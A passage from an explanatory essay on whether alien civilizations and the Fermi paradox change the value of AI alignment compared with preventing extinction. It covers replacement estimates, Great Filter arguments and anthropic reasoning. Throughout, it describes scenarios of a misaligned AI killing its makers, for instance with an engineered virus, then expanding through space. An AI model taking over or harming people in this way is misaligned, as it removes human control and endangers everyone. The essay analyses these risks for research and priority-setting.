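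MacAskill added that replacement could reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, and Riché agreed. That is about right on the numbers above, because if aliens are as good as us, q would have to exceed 90% for the reduction to be larger.

Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, approached the question from a person-affecting view, on which most of S is worth little. MacAskill pointed out an asymmetry between humans and aliens. Almost anything we do changes which humans will be born, so it is hard to say that we benefit particular future humans. Distant aliens will be the same individuals whatever we do, so we can benefit them by leaving them space. On such a view, other civilizations could raise the stakes of alignment instead of lowering them, because an expanding misaligned AI could harm them.

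### Soares's case against relying on aliens

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, argued in a 2022 essay that we shouldn't destroy ourselves and hope that aliens will create a good future instead. He defines a good future broadly, so it could include digital people, friendships with aliens and values that would astonish us. He still expects a misaligned AI to leave a future without value, and he ranks the likely results of alien rule far below those of human rule.

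Soares thinks a universe shaped by what a randomly chosen evolved alien species would want on reflection would be much better than an empty one, and that cruel species would be rare. But he suspects it would be orders of magnitude worse than a future run by humans who never built superintelligent AI. He ranks that human future far below one with aligned AI. His main reason for rating the alien future lower is that many advanced aliens may not be conscious. He puts the odds that many, rather than few, advanced species are sentient at between 1 to 2 and 1 to 3.

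To show that powerful intelligence doesn't require experience, Soares imagines a time machine that outputs random actions, checks whether a certain outcome has occurred and, if not, resets time and tries again. It would steer the world to that outcome as reliably as any genius, without planning, learning or feeling anything. Soares suspects that human consciousness was a fairly accidental product of our evolution, and that we overestimate how common consciousness is because we readily see minds even in comic-strip stick figures.

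The time machine shows that unconscious power is possible, not that evolution often produces it. Evolved creatures have limited brains and no resets, and consciousness might be a common way to cope with those limits. Soares gives about a one in four chance that his models contain huge mistakes here. Because a is an average, even a chance of that size can raise it substantially. He also guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If the other two-thirds solve alignment, and there is a one in four chance that they are as good as us and they are otherwise worth nothing, then a is about 0.17, which is well below 1 but not by orders of magnitude. Any value in the other cases would make it higher.

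With a at 0.17 and q at 0.84, preventing extinction gains 4.3 units, compared with 5 for alignment. Someone who shares Soares's doubts about aliens should therefore treat the two as nearly equal, as they would if we were alone.

The same essay explains why alignment still matters if we have neighbours. Soares expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away, which would leave a sphere about 250 million light years in radius for humanity to fill with something good or for a misaligned AI to ruin. That sphere is only a few millionths of the affectable universe, far less than Finnveden's 5%, but at the average density of galaxies implied by Ord's figures, it would still hold roughly 70,000 galaxies.

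Soares also doubts that we could keep this territory by surviving and refusing to build superintelligent AI. If we never built it, he gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower us, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control. He calls all his figures rough and unstable. But if they are anywhere near right, survival alone gains us less than a simple model suggests, because others would eventually take much of the space.

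### Could a misaligned AI's future be worth something?

So far, u has been set to zero. John asked Riché whether letting a misaligned AI loose was so different from letting another civilization take over. Riché thought it was, because alien civilizations are in the same position as ours, and some of them will align their AI with good values. A misaligned AI comes from a civilization that has already failed to do this, so its expected value is lower than that of a civilization whose outcome is still unknown.

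A future controlled by AI could be worth less than a human one and still have some value, for example if the AIs were conscious. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill was at least 80% confident that many AIs would be conscious if AI took over. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, expected a single AI to take over and thought it would not be conscious, since it would share neither our biology nor our evolutionary history. Fin Moorhouse replied that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably a simple worm, so either that worm was conscious, which would mean a very simple nervous system is enough, or consciousness evolved more than once. David Manheim thought unconscious systems were more likely because they would be simpler to build and more useful.

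Even if MacAskill is right, the AIs could be conscious without having good lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that an expanding AI might create huge numbers of digital minds as tools without caring how they fared. Evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure in animals, but designed minds would not inherit that bias, so by default their lives could be good or bad on balance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that a future shaped by human values would still be better on nearly every moral view.

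Their wider argument gives some reason to expect that u won't be extremely bad. The space of possible goals is vast, and very few of them are the exact opposite of ours. An AI with aims unrelated to ours would do harm mostly as a side effect. This is limited comfort, because side effects can still be very harmful, as factory farming is a side effect of a preference for eating meat.

Suppose the good and bad cases average out at u = 0.4. Alignment then gains 5 × 0.6, or 3 units, which is about 1.7 times the gain from preventing extinction, down from nearly three times. The AI's own future would be worth 2 units, still less than the 3.2 that aliens as good as us would produce in the same space. If aliens were only half as good, they would produce 1.6 units, and the AI's expansion would be better than our extinction. Which of these two outcomes is worse therefore depends on how the AI compares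 with the aliens, and nobody has met either.

It might be possible to raise u deliberately. MacAskill lists making AI-controlled futures better as a separate goal, and thinks that almost nobody will work on it unprompted. With 5 units of space, raising u by 0.1 would gain 0.5 units in every future where a misaligned AI expands, whether or not aliens would otherwise have taken that space.

### From survival to aligned expansion

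Riché multiplies his 84% for replacement by a cautious 90% for similarity and estimates that, without us, other civilizations would supply about 75% of our future's value. The practical conclusions he draws from this concern work that receives substantial funding. By his count, Open Philanthropy, a large funder in this field, gave 4% of its 2024 grant money to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% to risks from advanced AI.

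He then compares four kinds of work in a simple model. In his optimistic scenario, humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, and in his pessimistic one the chance is 1%. In both, an aligned AI always expands, a misaligned one expands half the time and produces nothing of value, and probabilities close to 0% or 100% are harder to shift. The figures give the value of each kind of work, with the best set at 100:

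| Work | Optimistic, no replacement | Optimistic, 75% replacement | Pessimistic, no replacement | Pessimistic, 75% replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction from war or pandemics | 56 | 14 | 26 | 6 |
| Stopping misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 56 | 0 | 19 |
| Raising the chance that an expansion is aligned | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Splitting effort between the first and third | 78 | 57 | 63 | 53 |

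Riché uses the last row to represent current AI safety work, which tries both to keep humanity alive and to align its AI. He argues that this work should instead aim to raise the third row, the chance of alignment given that something from Earth expands. Work that advances one of these aims may not advance the other.

Suppose that in 40 of 100 possible futures an aligned AI expands, in 20 a misaligned AI expands, and in 40 an early, badly made AI kills everyone and then stops working. A safety measure prevents ten of those extinctions. Because people in these ten worlds were careless, only two go on to align their later AI, and the other eight end with a misaligned expansion. The number of good futures rises from 40 to 42, but the share of expansions that are aligned falls from 67% to 60%. If aliens are half as good as we are and q is 0.84, they would have produced 2.1 units of value in each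 of the ten worlds had humanity died out, or 21 in all. Humanity's two successes produce 10 units, so the measure causes a net loss of 11, whereas in a universe without aliens it would have gained 10.

Riché offers this reversal as speculation, and it happens here only because the rescued worlds so rarely succeed at alignment. If five of the ten had succeeded, the measure would have gained 4 units. Work that only buys time is worth more if the people it saves are likely to solve alignment.

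In Riché's model, stopping misaligned AI from expanding (the second row of his table) has no value if we are alone but becomes a serious option if we aren't. He suggests training early AI systems to prefer not to settle space, and removing the preference later if they turn out to be aligned and willing to accept correction. But an AI that failed to learn the values its makers intended may also have failed to learn this preference, as Riché partly concedes.

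Some misaligned AIs might never expand. Riché notes that an AI needs less ability to destroy humanity than to also keep itself running afterward, and that developers may train AIs not to care about their own survival. If only half of AI catastrophes led to expansion, aliens as good as us would recover an average of 1.6 units per catastrophe. Preventing a catastrophe by aligning the AI would then gain 3.4 units instead of 5. This smaller gain is about 1.9 times the gain from preventing extinction.

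These comparisons are per percentage point of probability, but survival work and alignment work may not have the same number of points available. For the debate week, extinction meant the end of all intelligent life from Earth, so an AI that killed everyone but continued on its own could count as survival, though Tremlett wanted to exclude AIs without consciousness. On that definition, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill gave a rough 1% to 5% for a disaster from which intelligent life on Earth never recovers. If averting extinction gains 1.8 units, removing a full 5% risk would gain only 0.09 units. Alignment work would match that by moving 1.8 percentage points from misaligned to aligned expansion.

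## Does the silence make an AI catastrophe more likely or less?

Some people fear AI more because of the silence, since they suspect that AI destroys most civilizations before they become visible. Others fear it less, replying that an AI able to take a planet from its makers could probably reach other stars too, and we see no sign that any has.

AI could end a civilization in two ways that would look very different to observers on Earth. A misaligned AI could kill its makers and then spread through space. In the simple three-outcome model, this adds to p₂, the probability of a misaligned expansion. Or AI could help destroy its makers and stop working soon afterwards, perhaps because nobody was left to run the power stations. This adds to p₃, the probability that nothing from Earth expands.

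### AI as the Great Filter

The astronomer Michael Garrett makes a well-known case for alarm in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He assumes that technological civilizations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way and that all of them invent AI early on. He thinks rival groups are likely to weaponize AI before it becomes superintelligent, and machines that decide faster than people could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Later, a superintelligent AI might see its makers as a drain on energy and space and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus. A species living on several planets might survive a disaster on one, but AI is advancing much faster than space travel, so Garrett expects the disaster to come first.

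He then puts this into the Drake equation. He takes the product of the three astronomical factors to be about 0.1, and the product of the three factors for life, intelligence and technology to be another 0.1, which he calls optimistic. The galaxy then gains a new technological civilization about once a century. If each lasts only 100 to 200 years, one or two exist at any time, and radio telescopes would probably miss them because they cover only a small patch of sky at once.

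The calculation shows that the silence is consistent with civilizations being short-lived, but also with many other explanations. Garrett notes that biologists suggest far lower values for the three factors he sets at 0.1. If the product of those factors were a millionth, the galaxy would contain only 0.1 civilizations on average, even if each lasted a million years. That would be enough to explain why radio searches have found nothing, without any role for AI.

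A second problem is that, at one civilization per century, our galaxy would have produced 50 million over the past five billion years. If one in a million had ended with an AI that survived and spread, fifty such AIs would have set out across the galaxy, which a probe at a tenth of light speed can cross in about a million years. AI can explain why none is here only if it destroys nearly every civilization and almost never survives to spread afterward.

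A nuclear war between AI-directed armies could both destroy a civilization and explain the silence. In The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, Garrett describes competing military systems wiping out a whole civilization, "including the AI systems themselves". The engineered virus could not explain the silence, because it would leave a superintelligent AI in sole control of the planet. Garrett writes that a post-biological civilization would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He treats the absence of galaxy-spanning civilizations as further evidence of a filter, but it is also evidence against the part of his story in which the AI survives.

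Futurism's *Filter This* reports that Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University has also suggested superhuman AI as a candidate for the filter, and his suggestion faces the same difficulty. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts that AI is dangerous but argues that it is hard to explain why a civilization with both advanced AI and self-sustaining industry would not send out at least quiet probes. The paper also rejects the idea that every AI would be too rational to bother expanding, because what is rational depends on an AI's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge would have good reason to spread.

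A technology that arrives just before superintelligence, such as AI-powered weapons, might be a better candidate for the filter, since it would destroy civilizations before they had an AI that could outlive them. But a filter has to destroy nearly all civilizations, and they presumably invent things in different orders, so some would reach superintelligence first.

### An expanding AI would be visible

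Around 2010 Katja Grace, then writing a thesis on the Great Filter at the Australian National University, drew the opposite lesson from the silence. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, she considers an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rapidly improves itself and then reorganizes the reachable universe to suit its goals. Such an AI, spreading from our star, would have passed every step of the filter. If any earlier civilization within range had produced one, our part of the universe would already look different. So if we are about to produce one, we are roughly the first to do so in the region whose light has had time to reach us, and the whole filter must be behind us.

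Part of the filter may still lie ahead of us, and that possibility lowers the probability that Earth will ever produce an AI of this kind. In *Beware future filters* (2010), Hanson takes the filter to cut a star's chance of starting an expansion by at least twenty powers of ten. If even two of those twenty lie in our future, our chance of starting one is less than 1%.

Hanson learned from Grace that a misaligned AI cannot be part of a future filter if it leaves a visible mark. The standard example is an AI told to make paperclips that turns all the matter it can reach into them. As Hanson puts it, "we'd see the paperclips out there". For the same reason, he rules out descendants whose values drift away from ours and fast-spreading "grey goo" (tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever they touch). His remaining candidates are slower grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate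 change, nuclear war, a totalitarian government that ends growth, and unfriendly aliens.

None of these seemed to Hanson like a very good filter. Past wars and pandemics suggest that one of them might kill half of humanity, but killing everyone seems much less likely. Even if everyone died, intelligence might evolve again in other primates or mammals. Hanson still thought that almost all of the filter was probably in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, but he was not willing to risk our future on that assumption.

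His list does not include an AI that kills its makers and then breaks down, but Grace's argument does not rule one out. From a distance, the result would look the same as a pandemic.

### Four explanations for the silence

A simple calculation shows how much the silence supports each side. Suppose one of four things is true of civilizations in general, and you begin by thinking them equally likely:

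| What usually happens | Probability before looking | Chance of an empty sky if true | Probability after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter: almost nobody gets as far as we have | 25% | 1 | 33.2% |
| Silent self-destruction, without AI | 25% | 1 | 33.2% |
| Silent AI collapse: AI and its makers perish together | 25% | 1 | 33.2% |
| Visible AI expansion | 25% | 0.01 | 0.3% |

Multiplying the second column by the third gives 0.25 for each of the first three rows and 0.0025 for the last. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.7525, gives the last column. Visible expansion becomes about 75 times less probable. The other three explanations each become about a third more probable, and the silence is not evidence for any one of them over the others.

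The 0.01 chance of an empty sky is less certain than it looks, because people can only look from places that no expanding AI has taken, and AIs travelling at nearly the speed of light would give almost no warning. If this raises the chance of an empty sky, for people in a position to look, from 0.01 to 0.5, the probability of visible expansion falls only to 14%. Grace's argument is more convincing if AIs expand at a moderate speed, or if they have had so long to spread that hardly any space would be left unoccupied.

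The starting probabilities matter at least as much. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, used Grace's point to play down the danger of AI. One of the replies worked through an example with these starting figures:

- 70% that intelligent life is rare;
- 20% that it is common and visible;
- 5% that it is common but invisible;
- 5% that it often arises and destroys itself.

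An empty sky rules out the possibility given a 20% chance. The chance that intelligent life is rare then rises from 70% to 87.5%, while the chance of self-destruction rises only from 5% to 6.25%, as does the chance of the remaining possibility.

The silence makes an AI catastrophe only slightly more likely, because an early filter would have left the sky empty anyway. If you start with a probability E that civilizations are rare, the probability of an empty sky was already at least E, so seeing one can multiply the probability of any explanation by at most 1/E. If E is 70%, the limit is about 1.4. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* makes the same point about *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which allows more than 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about how often life begins.

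The same LessWrong reply explains why late filters are hard to believe in. The origin of life could easily be improbable by many orders of magnitude. Nuclear war could be as strong a filter only if something like 99.9999% of civilizations destroyed themselves this way, however different their history, geography and biology.

### How much the starting assumptions decide

In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Verendel and Häggström (2015) examined this dependence more formally to test Hanson and Bostrom's claim that finding alien life would be bad news.

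The path to a visible civilization has three steps, each with its own probability. A suitable planet develops simple life, at about the level of amoebas, with probability r. Simple life goes on to produce a civilization like ours with probability s, and that civilization becomes visible across the observable universe with probability f. If there are N suitable planets, the chance that none of them has produced a visible civilization is (1 − rsf)ᴺ. N may be around 10²², so rsf must be tiny to explain why we see none. The question is how much of this is due to a small f, since f covers the only step still ahead of us.

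They try three sets of starting assumptions. The first, a "uniform" prior, treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each probability. This gives almost no chance to extremely small values, which are quite possible for the origin of life. The second, a "log-uniform" prior, gives equal weight to every order of magnitude from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The third is also log-uniform but makes r, s and f equal, on the idea that a universe may be generally friendly or generally hostile to complexity.

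Verendel and Häggström present their results as graphs. For 10²² planets, their formula gives roughly these average values of f:

| Starting assumption | Before looking | After an empty sky | After also finding simple life on one planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, independent | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Log-uniform, independent | 0.43% | 0.42% | 0.35% |
| Log-uniform, all three equal | 0.43% | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 40 million |

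The silence reduces our hopes by more than 90% under the prior in the first row, by almost nothing under the second, and by a factor of about 20 million under the third. So someone using the second prior would be right to ignore the Fermi paradox, while someone using the third would be right to despair.

Finding simple life elsewhere is bad news in the first two rows, as Hanson and Bostrom said it would be, though only slightly in the second. In the third row it is good news, because it suggests a universe more favorable to complexity at every stage. Verendel and Häggström consider the third row's prior too extreme, since it allows no difference between the three probabilities, but they show in an appendix that mixing in a small amount of the uniform prior doesn't reverse the result.

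They think the worry about alien life still has some appeal, but call all such conclusions "highly tentative". In most sciences, independent evidence supports the prior, or there is enough data to make the prior unimportant. Here we have only one silent sky to observe. Research on whether the early and late steps tend to be hard together would help, as would a better understanding of how life began.

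### From "not the filter" to "not a danger"

The LessWrong post concludes from the absence of "paper-clippers burning the cosmic commons" that unfriendly AI might not be the existential risk to worry about most. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* reasons similarly. It argues that Earth is unlikely to be unique, so something must stop civilizations before they grow by another five to seven orders of magnitude. That might be self-annihilation, but it can't be an AI that consumes resources without limit. The post finds no good reason to worry about "conventional" existential risk but many reasons to worry about the Great Filter.

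Both posts treat other civilizations as a sample of what happens to those that build AI. The absence of visible AI catastrophes is reassuring only if many civilizations have built AI. If the filter comes early, few or no civilizations within sight ever did, and the silence is no evidence about whether our AI will be aligned. One reply to the LessWrong post makes this objection, arguing that getting this far may be very difficult, in which case we could be locally first and machine intelligence "might well represent humanity's biggest danger".

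Suppose you put the chance of a misaligned AI taking over and expanding at 30%, based on what you know about AI itself. If an early filter explains the silence, you keep that figure, because other civilizations then offer no evidence. If civilizations usually produce visible AI expansions, you raise it to 50%. If they usually destroy themselves first, you assume that we will too, whether or not AI is the cause.

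| Fate of Earth | Before looking | After an empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over and expands | 20% | 10% |
| AI and humanity perish together | 25% | 33% |
| Either AI catastrophe | 45% | 43% |

In this example, the silence halves the risk of an expanding takeover but barely changes the total risk from AI. With the LessWrong reply's starting figures, the risk of a takeover falls only from 31% to 26%. The drop is small because those figures already put most of the probability on an early filter, which makes intelligent life rare, and in that case the risk estimate comes from studying AI.

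Another reply points out that the Fermi paradox applies to colonizers of every kind, not only paperclip makers. An aligned AI that helped people settle other galaxies would be just as visible as a misaligned one. If the silence is a reason to doubt that our AI will fill the universe with paperclips, it is an equal reason to doubt that our descendants will fill it with anything good, which the post overlooks. The silence lowers both p₁ and p₂ but doesn't change the share of expansions that are aligned.

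### Grace's case for a late filter

An early filter limits what the silence can show, but the self-indication assumption (SIA) mostly removes that limit. In the LessWrong reply's example, SIA reduces the probability that intelligent life is rare from 87.5% to almost zero, because so few people would exist in such a universe. That leaves a 50% chance that others are invisible and a 50% chance that civilizations usually destroy themselves.

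*SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) argues for this using diagrams of three possible worlds with the filter in different places. Numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose the three worlds are equally probable at first, and each has a trillion suitable planets, of which on average one eventually produces an expanding civilization.

| Where the filter lies | Civilizations that reach our stage | Chance that each one expands | Probability under SIA |
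|---|---|---|---|
| Behind us | 1 | Certain | 1 in a billion |
| Half behind, half ahead | 1 million | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| Mostly ahead | 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Before applying SIA, our chance of expanding is about one in three, almost all of it from the first world. SIA weights each world by the number of civilizations in our position, and nearly all of those are in the third, so our chance of expanding falls to about three in a billion.

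The three-in-a-billion chance covers every kind of expansion from Earth, including expansion by a misaligned AI, so an AI that fills the universe is extremely unlikely. Grace therefore titled the argument *SIA says AI is no big threat*. The danger shifts to whatever stops civilizations without leaving a trace. In *Very Bad News*, Hanson responded by raising his estimate of existential risk "drastically".

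Grace's thesis then tested three principles for reasoning from our own existence, including SIA and the self-sampling assumption (SSA). According to its abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), two of the three reliably make extinction more probable than we would otherwise think, while SSA gives different results for some parameters. Hanson's summary that all three make future filters bigger omits this exception.

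One early supporter of the argument soon changed his mind. *SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's model ignores time, although we know roughly how old the universe and our galaxy are. A filter can look strong simply because other civilizations have not had time to reach us. In Lukas Finnveden's calculation, they are probably on their way but have not arrived, so the present silence does not require that anyone be doomed.

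Including time weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Olson and Ord take time into account and still find that SIA divides the prior probability of each value of f by f. Suppose you are 99% confident that half of all civilizations at our stage expand, and give a 1% chance to a late filter that lets only one in a million through. Dividing each probability by its value of f gives 1.98 for the first hypothesis and 10,000 for the late filter, so SIA makes you 99.98% sure of the filter. Cook's simulation could not produce this result, because he assumed that at least 1% of civilizations expand. If you accept SIA, your conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether a nearly impassable late filter deserves even a small prior probability. In *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, another LessWrong author objected to Grace's argument, then decided that it works.

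Another objection to Grace's argument is that SIA counts everyone who has experiences like ours, which could include people in computer simulations. Suppose the one expanding civilization in each of her three worlds runs 10¹⁵ simulations of civilizations like ours. The three worlds then contain almost equal numbers of people in our position, because a difference of a billion is negligible next to 10¹⁵, and SIA no longer strongly favors any location for the filter. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* makes this argument, and the LessWrong reply with the 70% figure adds that a believer in SIA should then be confident that AI is feasible in the world outside the simulation.

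This comfort depends on advanced civilizations wanting to run enormous numbers of such simulations. People inside one could not settle real galaxies, whatever they did about AI. They could still make their own world better or worse, but nearly all of the cosmic stakes would come from the small chance that we are not simulated.

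## If a Great Filter lies ahead, should we work on AI or on something else?

Someone who accepts Katja Grace's argument should be nearly certain that nothing from Earth will ever expand into space. That alone isn't enough reason to work on whatever stops civilizations, or to give up, because a good choice also depends on what our efforts would change. If a severe filter lies ahead, almost every effort to get past it fails.

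### What people have recommended

In a mailing-list message, Hanson (1996) estimated that if the filter lies ahead of us, we have about one chance in 10²⁰ of ever starting a wave of colonization. He thought we should then become "obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios". Two years later, he wrote that a filter ahead would mean at least one disaster, such as nuclear war or ecological collapse, is much more probable than it looks. He suggested that we might then protect ecosystems even at substantial cost to economic growth, be especially wary of physics experiments that could destroy the world, and give priority to projects like Biosphere 2, a sealed artificial ecosystem in Arizona, which could help some people survive. He wanted humanity to study where the filter lies before deciding whether to make such sacrifices.

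Bostrom's *Where Are They?* (2008) is more fatalistic. It says that if the filter is ahead, we must "relinquish all hope of ever colonizing the galaxy", because we have no reason to expect better luck than other species at our stage. Temporary collapses can't be the filter, since a civilization on a much older planet could fail a thousand times and still have arrived here long ago. Asteroids and supervolcanoes can't be the filter either, because some civilizations would escape them. The most likely candidate is a technology that virtually every civilization discovers and almost none survives. Bostrom calls the study of such dangers important and neglected, but he doesn't say how to divide effort among them, and in practical terms he mainly hopes that Mars turns out to be lifeless.

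Another possible policy combines Bostrom's test with Grace's point that an expanding AI would be visible. If the filter is ahead and leaves planets silent, perhaps effort should move from preventing misaligned superintelligence to preventing engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters that could end a civilization before it builds an AI able to outlive it. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik accepts that a late filter would have to be a disaster that doesn't involve advanced AI, but he recommends a different response.

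The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, wants faster AI development, continued economic growth and more research on the Fermi paradox. His main worry is alien AI rather than a late filter. He argues that any advanced aliens we meet will probably be superintelligent machines with reasons to destroy us or take our space. He thinks they may eventually kill us if we have no advanced AI of our own, and that having it would give us at least a small chance of survival.

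### The leverage objection

Suppose you are 99% sure that almost no civilization gets through the filter. If only one in a million does, work that increased our chance by a hundredth of its value would add one in 100 million. You give the other 1% to the possibility that our chance of survival is about 50%, in which case similar work might raise it to 51%.

| What is true | Credence | Gain in the chance of survival | Credence × gain |
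|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody gets through | 99% | 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Survival is roughly a coin toss | 1% | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |

About 99.99% of the expected benefit comes from the case you consider unlikely, in which no severe filter lies ahead. If you want Earth's civilization to survive and expand, the best work to choose is therefore whatever would be best in that case. On Hanson's 1996 figure, obsessive effort would achieve even less, because doubling a one in 10²⁰ chance adds only another 10⁻²⁰.

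This doesn't depend on a far-fetched possibility, since people buy insurance against events much less likely than 1%. The answer would change only if your credence in the coin toss fell below about one in a million. The self-indication assumption can lower it that far, and Tomasik works through a case where it strongly favours a late filter.

Tomasik counts about 11 trillion potentially habitable, Earth-sized planets in the Virgo Supercluster. Nobody from any of them seems to have reached us, so the whole filter must let through no more than about one planet in 10¹³. If humanity has a 10% chance of settling space, the early filter, meaning the part behind us, lets through at most one in 10¹². Tomasik compares this with the hypothesis that settling the galaxy is impossible for some unknown reason, so that civilizations could be as common as one per 10,000 planets. He gives this hypothesis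 a starting probability of about one in a thousand, because he knows of no plausible reason why settlement should be impossible. But it makes our existence 10⁸ times as likely, so after applying SIA it is 10⁵ times as probable as the early filter.

Tomasik would still act as if the filter were early, because a civilization that spreads could contain far more than 10⁵ times as many beings as one that stays on its home planet. Even Bostrom's estimate of 10²³ biological people is about 10¹³ times Earth's present population.

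### Tomasik's ranking

Tomasik applies the same reasoning to a longer list of explanations for the silence. He rates how plausible each one is in itself, how well it fits SIA and how much our efforts could achieve if it were true. A hypothesis should influence us roughly in proportion to the product of the three. These are some of his ratings:

| Explanation | Plausible in itself | Fit with SIA | Our impact if true |
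|---|---|---|---|
| Life or intelligence rarely arises | High | Low | High |
| Gamma-ray bursts sterilized planets until recently | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Hostile probes kill most young civilizations | Low | Low | Medium |
| Civilizations fail at a filter ahead of us | Low to medium | High | Low |
| Space-faring civilizations soon die out | Low | High | Low |
| Creating "baby universes" stops colonists leaving home | Low | High | High |

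The last row is Hanson's suggestion that creating a new universe with unlimited resources might be easy, but might also set off an explosion that traps its makers. It scores well on two counts, but Tomasik knows no independent reason to believe it. He finds the rarity of life by far the most straightforward explanation, and thinks it may remain the most important one despite its poor fit with SIA.

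The ratings are rough judgements, and Tomasik warns against trusting the products too much. His aim also differs from Bostrom's. He expects the settlement of space to increase suffering, so he uses "impact" to mean how much suffering we could prevent. Someone more hopeful would probably rank these explanations in much the same order, because our choices have the most effect if Earth's successors control a lot of space.

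### Adding up everyone who makes the same choice

In 2015 Tomasik dropped the SIA ratings and adopted anthropic decision theory. If the filter is late, more people make the same choice as we do, but fewer of their civilizations expand. Lukas Finnveden argued in 2019 that these two effects roughly cancel, at least for someone who adds up value impartially and thinks most of it lies in the future. Our focus should then depend mainly on how likely each scenario seemed before we reasoned from our own existence.

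In the earlier example, someone gives a 1% chance to a late filter that lets one civilization in a million through, and SIA raises that to 99.98%. Suppose this person is considering alignment work that matters only if something from Earth expands. Under the optimistic hypothesis, half of all civilizations expand, so the probability that this hypothesis is true and something from Earth expands is 0.02% times a half, or about 10⁻⁴. The corresponding probability for the late filter is 99.98% times one in a million, or about 10⁻⁶. For this decision, the optimistic hypothesis therefore outweighs the late filter by 99 to 1, the same odds the person started with.

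The leverage objection is sound if your 99% credence in a late filter comes from SIA, which already counts the extra civilizations, or if you count only your own effects. It fails if the 99% comes from ordinary evidence, such as the ruins of many dead civilizations on nearby planets, and you also count the choices of everyone like you. A million times as many civilizations would then offset effects a million times smaller, so the late filter would keep its full 99% weight. Astronomers have found no such ruins, and most of the case for a nearly impassable late filter comes from SIA.

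Finnveden points out that the cancellation is not exact. If nobody can travel between galaxies, technology has probably stalled earlier than we expected, leaving less value at stake. But latecomers like us would also lose less to older civilizations, because they could not have taken the distant galaxies first. He did not estimate either effect.

Tristan Cook makes a related bet in the Center on Long-Term Risk study. He divides the people in our exact situation into those whose civilization will expand, those whose civilization won't, and those in small or short-lived simulations. He bases decisions entirely on the first group, because he assumes that at least 1% of civilizations expand and because a single expanding civilization would control vastly more than one that doesn't.

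The second reason holds even if the percentage is much lower. In Cook's more crowded example world, an expanding civilization gets at least 100,000 galaxies, which would hold about 5 × 10¹⁵ stars by the lower of Ord's star counts. If only one civilization in a trillion expanded, the average would still be about 5,000 stars for each civilization that reached our stage, compared with one for a civilization that stayed at home. But following the wager would then mean staking nearly everything on a one-in-a-trillion chance. Many people reasonably distrust such arguments, even if they accept the arithmetic.

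Cook considers another objection, that if the effects of our actions fade before any expansion begins, being in a civilization that expands gives us no extra influence. He answers that an advanced AI may lock in its values, its way of making decisions or its commitments. This makes the wager especially relevant to alignment. The wager also supports preventing extinction, which is permanent too, but gives less support to work whose benefits might fade over a few centuries.

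### Could we escape a late filter?

The figure of one part in 10⁸ assumes that our efforts are not much better than other civilizations'. Perhaps most civilizations fall into a trap they never notice, and a civilization that did notice could avoid it. Hanson hoped that knowing about a filter would at least help us improve our chances.

Carl Shulman argues that if almost no civilization gets through the Great Filter, our adopting a plan for getting through is strong evidence that the plan doesn't work, since others have presumably adopted it too. He compares this to plans for escaping death. To expect success, we would have to be very confident that we were highly unusual in adopting the plan, and knowing about the Great Filter is not unusual enough.

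To have a good chance of getting through a filter that lies ahead, we would need a plan that few other civilizations have tried. Suppose one civilization in a million gets through and a tenth of all civilizations try a certain plan. The plan can't succeed more than once in 100,000 attempts, or more than one civilization in a million would get through. For a plan to have a one-in-a-hundred chance, no more than one civilization in 10,000 can have tried it. Refuges, disease surveillance and arms control would probably occur to almost any species worried about its survival. A plan that depended on a rare accident of our history would be more promising, but it is hard to say what that plan would be.

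A late filter need not be a disaster, since it could just be that no civilization can send probes to other stars. Tomasik thinks that if a filter lies ahead, this would explain the silence better than self-destruction would, because it would apply to every civilization, whereas self-destruction has to happen separately on each planet.

If interstellar probes are impossible, our descendants might live around the Sun for billions of years, and the silence would not be evidence about how dangerous AI is. Misaligned AIs might have taken over on thousands of planets and been unable to leave. It would then be a mistake to move effort away from AI on the grounds that the filter must be something else.

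### People who are already alive

The leverage objection is about our chance of surviving to expand. But for people who care mainly about those already alive, delaying a disaster can be worth almost as much as preventing it. A 30-year delay would give eight billion people up to 240 billion more years of life in total, even if extinction followed.

Shulman's argument has little force against precautions that only delay disaster. The silence may suggest that civilizations fail before they spread, but it is almost no evidence of whether they last another fifty years or five thousand. Bostrom calls a thousand years a sneeze on the timescale of the galaxy. A precaution that many doomed civilizations took could therefore have worked well for everyone alive at the time.

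Late-filter worlds also matter more to people who add up everyone's welfare but count only existing people and animals. Finnveden notes that more civilizations make the same choice in these worlds, while losing the galaxies matters very little to them. He thinks most of these people's expected impact comes from worlds where we are very unlikely to leave the solar system, though he does not know what they should do differently.

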